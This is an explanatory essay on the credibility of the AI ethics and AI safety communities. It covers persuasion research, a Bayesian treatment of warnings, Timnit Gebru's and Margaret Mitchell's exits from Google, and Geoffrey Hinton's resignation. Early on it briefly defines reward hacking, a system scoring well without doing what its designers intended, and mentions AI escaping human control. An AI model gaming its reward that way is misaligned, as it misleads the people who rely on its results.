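# How the AI ethics and AI safety communities gain and lose credibility

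## The two communities and what makes a warning believable

Two groups of researchers and advocates warn about artificial intelligence (AI). The AI ethics community studies harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of labour, and asks who holds power over the technology. The AI safety community works to prevent advanced AI from escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. Both took their present form in the mid-2010s. Each has since published research, advised governments, sent staff into AI companies and accused those companies of carelessness. Each has been believed in some places and scorned in others.

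In this history, credibility means an audience's readiness to accept a claim because of who makes it. It depends on the listener as much as the speaker, so the same person can have plenty of it with a journalist and none with a chief executive. It is also separate from truth, since people without credibility are sometimes right.

### What each community studies

Outsiders often don't realize that AI ethics and AI safety are separate communities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were near-synonyms only months before he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, according to Häggström (2024) in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He then learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who writes mostly from the safety side, considers this exaggerated but not baseless, and says the communities differ in emphasis.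 Safety work focuses on existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of control over the future. Ethics work focuses on issues with present systems, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy used in training. Häggström advises against the labels "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts now expect the systems that worry the safety community to arrive within years.

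The two communities have different origins. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on machines more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned their concern into an engineering agenda of five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, shaped the field's priorities and supplied much of its money and staff. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other.

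Suppose a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men. In Roytburg and Miller's account of the two traditions, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, such as training the program to imitate past hiring decisions when its makers wanted it to find good workers. An ethics researcher would ask why the past decisions favoured men, who chose the data, and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. They might conclude that the firm should not use such a program at all.

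Both communities include many computer scientists, along with researchers from a wide range of other disciplines. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers across the combined field for *Studying People to Study AI*.Thirty-two called their work technical, 26 sociotechnical (the study of AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance and 10 normative (moral philosophy and related fields). Most of the sample came from one conference, so these proportions may not represent the whole field.

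AI ethics has its own peer-reviewed conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both dating from 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences and also post new results online as preprints and blog posts. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, lists web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as other ways the community spreads its ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes an intellectual ecosystem that shed the baggage of academia and perhaps some of its strengths. Results reach sympathetic readers quickly this way, but a professor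 or civil servant who relies on peer review as a filter has less basis for judging their credibility.

The ethics community has university centres and independent organisations such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. The safety community has non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and research teams inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Public bodies now matter too. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Canada and Australia among the institutions that turned a field with one main donor into an international and increasingly governmental one.

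Many people fit both descriptions. Roytburg and Miller classed as mixed 51% of the 4,564 authors who had published at least two relevant papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Their test is loose, since a single keyword from the other community's list is enough to make an author mixed, and collaboration between the communities is much rarer. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference supplied most of Bo and colleagues' sample, exists to bring the two together. Other people fit neither description. Bo and colleagues deliberately left room for independent researchers, governance staff who never publish, and people who feel shut out by narrow definitions of AI safety.

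The definition of AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favour a simple one, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. A study of racial bias in policing software would then be safety research, and most of the AI ethics community would belong to the AI safety community. The two authors concede that this clashes with how safety researchers and organisations use the term, which is the usage behind the ordinary division into two communities.

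### Four audiences

Companies, governments, news media and the public use these warnings differently. A company would have to spend money to heed one. Its engineers can check many of the technical claims, and they want to know what to change. Roytburg and Miller identify a standing complaint about AI ethics from industry, which they call the scoping argument: calls for justice or inclusion may be right and still give an engineer nothing specific to do to a model. A government has to defend its decisions to legislatures, courts and lobbyists, so it can more easily act on a warning backed by an official report or an academic consensus. Journalists need something new, from a source they can name, before their deadline. The public learns about both communities mainly from journalists.

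Audiences also differ in how closely they listen. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students a persuasive message from a likable or an unlikable person, with either two arguments or six. Students who expected to discuss the topic at a later session were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were swayed by likability instead. An official drafting an AI law is like the students preparing to discuss the topic, while someone glancing at a headline is like the others. A likable speaker with thin arguments could therefore persuade a television audience more easily than a legislative committee.

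Scientists who campaign about the climate have long worried about a similar split. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate experts in the United States and Britain about losing credibility with the public and with fellow scientists. The experts worried more about fellow scientists, because peers decide whose research counts. Earlier surveys reviewed in the paper mostly found that advocacy did not harm a scientist's standing with the public, except possibly when the scientist backed a contested proposal such as building nuclear power stations. A climate scientist who joins a protest may therefore lose little credibility with the public but a good deal with colleagues.

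The same fact about a speaker can raise their credibility with one audience and lower it with another. Engineers see a job at a leading AI company as a mark of competence because they know how hard it is to get, while a sceptical reporter sees it as a conflict of interest. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, noted in announcing a talk by Shazeda Ahmed that members of the safety community work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. The community can therefore reach several audiences, but each has a reason to wonder whom the speaker works for.

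### Expertise, trust and self-interest

Psychologists usually split credibility into two parts. A Macmillan social psychology textbook defines it as how expert and how trustworthy an audience perceives a source to be. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment. Students at Yale read short articles on four disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each version of an article had the same wording for everyone who read it, but the source named at the end varied. For the submarine article, the source was either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% rated trustworthy.

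Right after reading, a net 23.0% of cases had shifted towards the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it was not. The students learned the facts equally well from both, scoring 3.36 and 3.26 out of 4 on a quiz. Hovland and Weiss concluded that distrust interferes with acceptance but not with learning. Four weeks later, the gap in opinion had disappeared. The net shift had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss called this a sleeper effect, in which readers remembered the content but stopped connecting it with the source.

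It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. The main analysis used a captive audience of 61 students and sources who might plausibly have taken either side. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect where people cannot think of the issue without thinking of the advocate, which is roughly the position of a few famous figures in the AI debate. The study also had no neutral source, so it cannot separate the effect of trusting a source from the effect of distrusting one. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) found that a highly credible source could be more persuasive than a less credible one, less persuasive, or equally persuasive, depending on the conditions. Its results suggest that the audience's prior opinion is an important part of the reason.

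Expertise and trustworthiness do not simply add up. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value used cars on the advice of sources who varied in mechanical skill and who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. Skill amplified the effect of bias. A simplified version of their model shows why. Let the judge start with a value $s_0$ and hear an estimate $s$, which the judge shifts by an amount $b$ to correct for the source's bias. The verdict is a weighted average:

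$$J=\frac{w_0 s_0+w(s+b)}{w_0+w}$$

The weight $w$ grows with the source's expertise and multiplies both the estimate and the correction $b$. People therefore correct an estimate from an expert friend of the seller a great deal, but barely correct one from an ignorant friend, whose opinion hardly counts. This may be awkward for the most knowledgeable people in AI, who tend to work for companies that sell it.

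One way to be more believable is to speak against interest, which means saying something that would lose the speaker money, position or reputation if people believed it. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966), a criminal argued about the powers of the courts. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when arguing for weaker courts. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, citing the same study, reports that the same kind of speaker was very persuasive when calling for stronger law enforcement.

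Eagly, Wood and Chaiken worked out the reasoning behind such effects in a 1978 experiment, which Wood describes in detail in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants read a speech in favour of strict environmental measures, given by a lawyer running for mayor in a small western town where a company was polluting a river. Some learned that the lawyer had a background either in industry or with environmental groups. Others learned that the audience was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism. The speech was less persuasive when readers could predict its position from the lawyer's background or audience. When the lawyer took a position they didn't expect, they inferred that the facts must have compelled it.

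Readers discounted the predictable lawyer for two reasons. A candidate with an environmentalist past seemed sincere but one-sided, which the experimenters called a knowledge bias. A candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed insincere, which they called a reporting bias. At an AI company, an employee who praises the company's safety record invites suspicion of a reporting bias. Resigning partly removes that suspicion, but it does nothing about a knowledge bias. If a listener thinks the employee spent ten years among people who talk of little but extinction, or of little but corporate power, the resignation shows only that the employee's beliefs are sincere.

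Wood also reported that the predicted effects did not always appear. In one earlier experiment, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker readers knew nothing about. Wood also suspected that when a message is very far from what listeners already think, they may call it biased whoever delivers it. Forecasts of human extinction may meet this response because they are so far from ordinary opinion.

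Surprise can also add credibility between the communities. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) urge people on each side to act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they agree with the other. This could work because, according to the Macmillan textbook, agreement on questions of fact raises our confidence more when it comes from people unlike us than from people like us, who may have picked up the same faulty information.

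### Who counts as a proper scientist

Much of the argument between the communities concerns who deserves a hearing. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this activity "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), meaning efforts to mark some people or questions as proper science and others as outside it. His best-known case is John Tyndall, a physicist and lecturer in Victorian Britain who was competing with both the clergy and engineers for public support. Tyndall presented science as practical and tested by experience when he argued against the clergy, but as pure and theoretical when he argued against engineers. Gieryn argued that scientists draw the line where it serves them, whether to win territory, to expel rivals as amateurs or cranks, or to keep outsiders from controlling their work.

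Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh apply the idea to AI, where the stakes include funding and policymakers' attention. Some in the safety camp dismiss ethics researchers as deniers of what AI can do, or as people with "non-technical" concerns. In the other direction, Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, calling existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Another claim is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by drawing away attention and resources. Whether this is true is an empirical question, but the claim can also let a speaker dismiss the subject without discussing whether the danger exists. Häggström reports that calls for the other side to give up public attention come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, though Häggström belongs to the safety camp.

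Outsiders can sometimes gain credibility in a scientific field. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how American AIDS activists, most of them with no scientific training, won a say in medical research in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They learned enough virology and trial statistics to argue with specialists on their own terms. They could also claim to speak for patients, whose trust researchers needed because a distrusted trial would fail to recruit or would lose volunteers to other drugs. They combined moral and methodological arguments, saying that a trial that admitted only tidy cases was unfair to everyone else and gave doctors little information about the people they would treat. Where biostatisticians already disagreed, the activists took a side and gained allies. They ended up with seats on the committees that planned federal trials, but the activists who mastered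 the science drifted away from those who had not.

Neither AI community comes out of the comparison entirely well. Ethics researchers often have a good claim to speak for people harmed by AI systems, but a company can usually launch a product without those people's consent. Safety researchers speak the engineers' language and often work in the laboratories. They might withhold their labour, which is scarce, but this would be effective only if enough of them did it together.

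### False alarms

The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, is the loss of belief in later warnings after earlier ones appear to have been false. Critics of the AI ethics and AI safety communities predict that both will lose credibility this way. The evidence from natural disasters is mixed, which is surprising because the effect sounds like common sense.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more recent false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths, which would be consistent with people having stopped taking shelter. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) studied South Carolina residents who faced two hurricanes in one summer. The first largely spared them, but the study found little evidence that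 this false alarm discouraged people from evacuating for the second. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people would take shelter. One possible explanation is that people forgive a near miss when they can see why the forecaster was worried.

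Tornado forecasters issue thousands of warnings and are visibly right some of the time, but nobody can build a record of correct predictions of human extinction from AI. Audiences can only see such a warning fail or remain unresolved. If someone gives a 10% chance of disaster, a decade without one hardly refutes them, though many listeners will feel that it does. Warnings about present harms mostly avoid these problems because reporters can find the victims of a biased system.

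### How much a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a warning ought to change a belief. Write $G$ for "the danger is grave" and $W$ for the warning:

$$\frac{P(G\mid W)}{P(\text{not }G\mid W)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(W\mid G)}{P(W\mid \text{not }G)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often people would give the warning if the danger were grave with how often they would give it if it were not. All the numbers below are invented.

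Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and then an AI company announces that its technology could be catastrophic. The company might say this even if the danger weren't grave, since such talk also makes a product sound powerful. If it would give the warning with probability 0.6 when the danger is grave and 0.4 when it isn't, the warning is 1.5 times as likely in the first case, and the listener's estimate rises to about 14%. In 100 such worlds, the company would warn in 6 of the 10 where the danger is grave and in 36 of the 90 where it isn't. So 36 of the 42 warnings would be false alarms, though the company may be sincere in all of them.

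Now suppose one particular employee, whom the listener had in mind beforehand, gives up a well-paid job and says the danger is why. If the probability of this is 0.05 when the danger is grave and 0.005 when it isn't, it is 10 times as likely in the first case, and the listener's belief that the danger is grave rises from about 10% to about 53%.

The sacrifice matters only because it makes resignation rarer in the safe worlds than in the dangerous ones. If a bigger financial loss halved both probabilities, the ratio would still be 10 and the resignation would be no stronger as evidence. Other motives weaken the evidence, because employees also leave over quarrels, exhaustion or a plan to start a rival firm, and some may then cite the danger. If that raised the probability of such a resignation in the safe worlds from 0.005 to 0.02, belief in the danger would reach only about 22%.

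The calculation also assumes that the listener chose the employee in advance, but newspaper readers almost always learn the employee's name because of the resignation. Suppose that the company has 1,000 employees who decide independently. Even if the danger is not grave, the chance that at least one resigns in protest is $1-0.995^{1000}$, or about 99%. If the danger is grave, the chance is practically 100%. The ratio of these chances is barely above 1, so the news that somebody resigned, taken alone, raises the listener's estimate of the chance of grave danger from 10% to about 10.1%.

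The number of resignations is far more informative. On these figures, the expected number is about 5 in a safe world and about 50 in a dangerous one. A listener should worry less than before on learning that exactly 19 people resigned in protest, but more if the number is 20. However, real employees do not decide independently. Friends leave together, and one public departure encourages the next, so 20 resignations from a single close-knit team may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

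## Companies' treatment of AI ethics researchers

The best-known dispute in AI ethics is partly about whether a researcher resigned or was fired. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, left the company during an argument over a research paper. Google called her departure a resignation, and Gebru called it a firing. The distinction matters because an employee who resigns in protest accepts a loss in order to give a warning, while a dismissal is the company's decision and is better evidence of what the employer will tolerate than of whether the critic is right.

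### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru, a computer scientist, joined Google in 2018 and led the team with Margaret Mitchell, who had started it. Gebru was already well known. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* notes that she had worked on a 2018 study in which facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. Google often promoted her work to show its commitment to AI ethics, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021).

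In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru described her two years at Google as "constant fighting" with some progress. Mitchell was about to quit two months after Gebru arrived. Their team then grew to about 12 people, including two social scientists, and senior staff at Google Cloud sought its advice. But Gebru felt that some vice-presidents did not respect the team's expertise, and she said that public-relations and policy staff had watered down the results of earlier papers.

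The disputed paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", was about large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. Gebru and Mitchell wrote the paper with Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and several others. The title compares the models to parrots that repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them.

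MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four main concerns in the draft paper. First, training large language models takes so much electricity and money that wealthy organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. Second, the training text is too large for anyone to check, so a model can absorb racist and sexist language and will poorly reflect countries with little presence online. Third, work on ever larger models takes effort away from systems that might understand language or learn from smaller, carefully chosen data. Fourth, fluent text can mislead people. The draft cites the case of a Palestinian man who was arrested in 2017 after Facebook mistranslated "good morning" in his post as "attack them".

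Gebru said that she told the public-relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that for two months they only asked her for updates. The week before Thanksgiving, she was called to a meeting with about two and a half hours' notice. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, told her to retract the paper by 27 November. The objections were in a confidential document that Gebru's manager could read to her, but she could not learn who had written it. She spent Thanksgiving Day writing a six-page reply. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it.

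Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave a different account in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full with one of Gebru's. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google requires two weeks for a review, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers then decided that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

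Gebru and Dean could both be right about the timing, since she described early, informal notice and he described the formal review. Dean's complaint about missing research is less convincing as a reason to withdraw the paper. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though it argued that this work was not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Gaps in the references would normally lead to a request for changes, and Gebru had asked what changes Google wanted. The conference published the paper in March 2021. Gebru doubted that the paper alone explained what happened to her.

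### Firing or resignation

The two sides agree on much of what came next. Gebru told Google that she would leave unless it met certain conditions. Dean said one condition was that Google name everyone whom managers had consulted about the paper. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru proposed to leave after a transition period. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for acting on them. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, Google rejected her conditions, accepted her resignation with immediate effect and cut off her email. It added that her message to the list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

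"Firing" seems a better word than "resignation" for Gebru's departure. She had offered to leave later, and Google chose to end her employment at once while criticising her conduct, though it can fairly answer that she raised the possibility of leaving first. The word affects her credibility, because people who hear that she resigned over an ultimatum may picture an unreasonable colleague, while those who hear that Google fired her over a paper may suspect that the paper was true and embarrassing. Neither inference is safe, since a company can suppress a mistaken paper or lose patience with a researcher whose paper is sound.

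Within two days, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter protesting Gebru's treatment as "unprecedented research censorship". By 15 December, over 2,600 employees had signed, along with 4,300 people from universities, industry and civil society. Her own team sent demands to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. According to Fortune (2020), they wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job, apologise to her and commit publicly to academic integrity. Nine members of Congress also wrote to ask Google what had happened.

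### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's promises

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her corporate email. A source told Axios that she had used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google fired her on 19 February. In a statement published in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and that the violations included "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*.

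Mitchell's case is weaker evidence of suppression than Gebru's. Google cited an offence that many employers would punish, and someone gathering evidence of discrimination can still break a security rule. But Mitchell had also co-written the disputed paper and criticised Google in public, so its managers had other reasons to want her gone. An outsider who hasn't seen the files cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

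On the day it fired Mitchell, Google announced the changes it would make after its inquiry into Gebru's departure, but did not disclose the inquiry's findings. It would tie vice-presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, streamline its approval of research papers, hire more staff to work on employee retention and change how it handled sensitive departures. Dean apologised for a lack of sensitivity. Gebru replied on Twitter that Google was now promising some of what she had "presumably got fired asking for", as The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) reported.

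That week Google also put Marian Croak in charge of its ethical AI research. Croak was a distinguished engineer known for work on internet telephony, but had published nothing directly on AI ethics. In May 2021 Croak promised to double the research staff to 200. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Google would not give figures, and the former team member Alex Hanna said that the expansion "definitely hasn't happened". Hanna also called the approval of papers arbitrary because it depended so much on the reviewer, and Google would not say whether it had changed the process. Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, said that bringing five or six teams under one leadership had given them a clearer mission and better connections across the company.

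Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she left Google. The institute studies how AI affects marginalised people, especially in Africa and among African immigrants in the United States. One early project used satellite images to trace the legacy of apartheid in South African townships. Hanna and Dylan Baker, a software engineer on Gebru's old team, joined in February 2022.

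### Cuts to ethics teams

Meredith Whittaker left Google in July 2019. She had co-founded the AI Now Institute and helped organise the 2018 walkout, in which thousands of employees protested against Google's handling of sexual harassment. In April 2019 she told colleagues that Google had said she must give up her work at the institute to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating against her.

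Other companies later cut whole teams. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, and in November 2023 it moved most of its Responsible AI staff to generative AI. Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off one of its ethics teams in early 2023. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Microsoft defended the decision by saying it had moved individual ethics workers into its product groups.

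Twitter and Microsoft were laying off thousands of other people at the time, so these cuts do not prove that either company was particularly hostile to ethics. Microsoft's explanation is also plausible in principle, because a researcher inside a product group can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. But that researcher may then answer to a manager with a launch date to meet.

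Google has repeatedly reorganised its ethics staff. In January 2024 the small Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai. Google transferred 90% of the team to its trust and safety division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

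In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles, removing its 2018 promises not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people or for surveillance that violated international norms. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments support national security, according to Fortune (2025). Google also dropped its diversity hiring targets, which were separate from the link to executive pay that it had announced in 2021. It cited court decisions and presidential orders that affected it as a federal contractor, HR Grapevine (2025) reported. Google (2026) later said that the revised principles still guided its work and that human experts oversaw its most advanced systems.

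In August 2026 Google was preparing to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to its global affairs organisation. The move would bring them closer to the company's lobbyists, and some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at finding risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions a fear that staff would lose access. The team is much larger than the 12-person group Gebru described, so headcount alone would make the situation look better than it is. That same month, OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left less than a year after joining, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026).

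### How ethics staff get things done

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and workshops. The interviewees sometimes changed products, but usually by persuading colleagues, because they had little authority to order changes. This only partly supports the view of some critics, who dismiss such jobs as ethics washing, the use of ethics staff or principles to look responsible without changing conduct.

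Ethics teams depended on sponsors, but a former ethics worker at a large company said that vice-presidents had no incentive to back a team that might delay someone else's launch. Product managers controlled the time and money for fairness checks, and they often called in the ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when any change threatened the deadline. Engineers were mostly friendly and agreed that the problem mattered, but said they had to launch.

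Company targets made ethics work harder. An intern at a firm that depended on user engagement was supposed to find evidence that slowing the spread of harmful content would cost the firm less than leaving it alone, but he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Each reorganisation can break up the personal relationships that ethics staff rely on for influence. Some staff adapted by changing their vocabulary. One rarely said "ethics" or "fairness" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

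Ethics workers could face considerable personal risk. One, whom the researchers call Dave, left a company after realising that he might have to tell teams to cancel a launch and would have no protection if they resented it. Many interviewees mentioned Gebru as an example of this risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. Her dismissal may have made other ethics staff more cautious, which would harm the whole community even if her own reputation grew. A minority of interviewees described a better system, in which every new product had an early impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses.

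*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) covers software engineers in general, including many outside AI and large technology firms. It draws on 115 survey responses collected in the summer of 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. An engineer's chance of getting a concern addressed depended heavily on how much of the business it threatened. One engineer noticed an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and the firm investigated and fixed it. The same engineer later warned that rounding off map coordinates could wrongly deny people insurance. The client said she didn't care, a manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, saw no point in complaining because the only remedy would have been to close the company.

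Money and immigration status also limited what people could do. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to refuse work, while those on H-1B visas might have to leave the United States if they lost their job and could not quickly find another. Resignations had mixed results. One client cancelled a project after an engineer left, but another company hired a replacement.

Neither study can show how common these experiences are. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. One of that study's four authors worked at Google Research, which may have improved the team's access but made some people wary. IT Brew (2026) reports that over half of the 421 developers who answered a later survey, in 2024, had regretted the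 social impact of a project at their current employer, which suggests that unease is widespread.

Acting together may work better than acting alone. One of Widder's interviewees thought that managers would take an ultimatum more seriously if they stood to lose many employees. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) examined 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and described several successful campaigns. However, more than 2,600 employees signed the Google petition and Gebru still did not return, perhaps because a signed letter harms a company much less than a strike does.

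### Standing inside and outside the company

Gebru and Mitchell lost only some of their credibility inside companies when Google dismissed them. Gebru's trouble with senior managers began well before she left, so her lack of standing with them was more a cause of her dismissal than a result. Ordinary employees supported her in large numbers afterwards. Both researchers lost access to Google's unreleased products and to the people building them. Mitchell kept the respect of at least part of the industry, since the AI company Hugging Face hired her in late 2021.

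Outside companies, the dispute most plausibly raised Gebru's credibility with the news media. She was prominent in her field before December 2020, but the dispute brought her coverage that research papers rarely attract. *Time* named her one of its most influential people in 2022, before ChatGPT made language models widely known, so the later boom cannot explain her selection, though her research and the founding of DAIR might. Interest in her work has lasted, and in September 2026 she was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award.

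The evidence is more mixed for academics. Thousands of outsiders signed the petition, and *Nature* put Gebru on its 2021 list of ten people who shaped science. But many signatories may have admired her already, and people can object to censorship without agreeing with the paper. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his.

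The evidence is weakest for regulators. The members of Congress who wrote to Google could ask about Gebru's treatment without accepting her views on language models. Whittaker later advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, so her public fight with Google did not disqualify her. But she had also spent years building up a research institute, and the commission might have wanted her regardless of the fight.

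A fair test of how dismissal affects credibility would compare dismissed researchers with similar researchers who stayed, measuring their credibility before and after. Famous cases don't allow this comparison, because the researchers became famous partly through being dismissed. Researchers who leave quietly or sign a confidentiality agreement hardly appear in the record. Dave's departure is known only because he agreed to an anonymous interview.

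Quiet successes are even harder to count, since the people responsible often have good reason to disguise them. One of Widder's interviewees worried that a system for identifying faces would be biased and useful for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed for the project and persuaded them to build a system that only checks whether two photographs show the same person.

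## Resignations and warnings by AI safety researchers and senior scientists

Most of the best-known warnings about catastrophic AI came from people who chose to leave their companies. Some risked a lot of money by leaving, while others risked very little. One of the most widely read warnings came from a researcher who kept his job.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google after ten years. He was 75 and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for research on neural networks, which underlie nearly all modern AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away but no longer believed it, and that part of him now regretted his life's work.

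Some readers thought Hinton had left to attack Google. He denied this on Twitter the same day, writing that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly". He told MIT Technology Review that he was also getting too old for detailed technical work. Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's treatment of Gebru, thanked Hinton for a decade of contributions.

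Listeners had few easy reasons to discount Hinton. He no longer had an employer to please, and he had not spent years in the AI safety community absorbing its views. Most people would also expect an inventor to defend his invention. His financial sacrifice was small, since he was near retirement and he and two students had sold a company to Google for $44 million in 2013. Speaking out was hard for him mainly because it was awkward to doubt his own work in public. His expertise also had limits, because someone can know exactly how neural networks learn and still predict poorly what people will do with them.

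ChatGPT was five months old when Hinton gave his warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that the public was astonished by AI at the time and that there was no backlash for the warning to build on. Hinton has since put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

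The day after the announcement, CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hinton about earlier critics at Google, including Gebru. Hinton answered that their concerns were different from his and less "existentially serious", and that it is easier to speak out after leaving. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told *Fast Company* that Hinton had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they were taking real risks at a much earlier stage of their careers. She also objected to his ranking of the dangers, arguing that present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and can be existential for them even if they do not threaten a wealthy scientist. Mitchell said that Hinton could have used the moment to say that firing Gebru was wrong.

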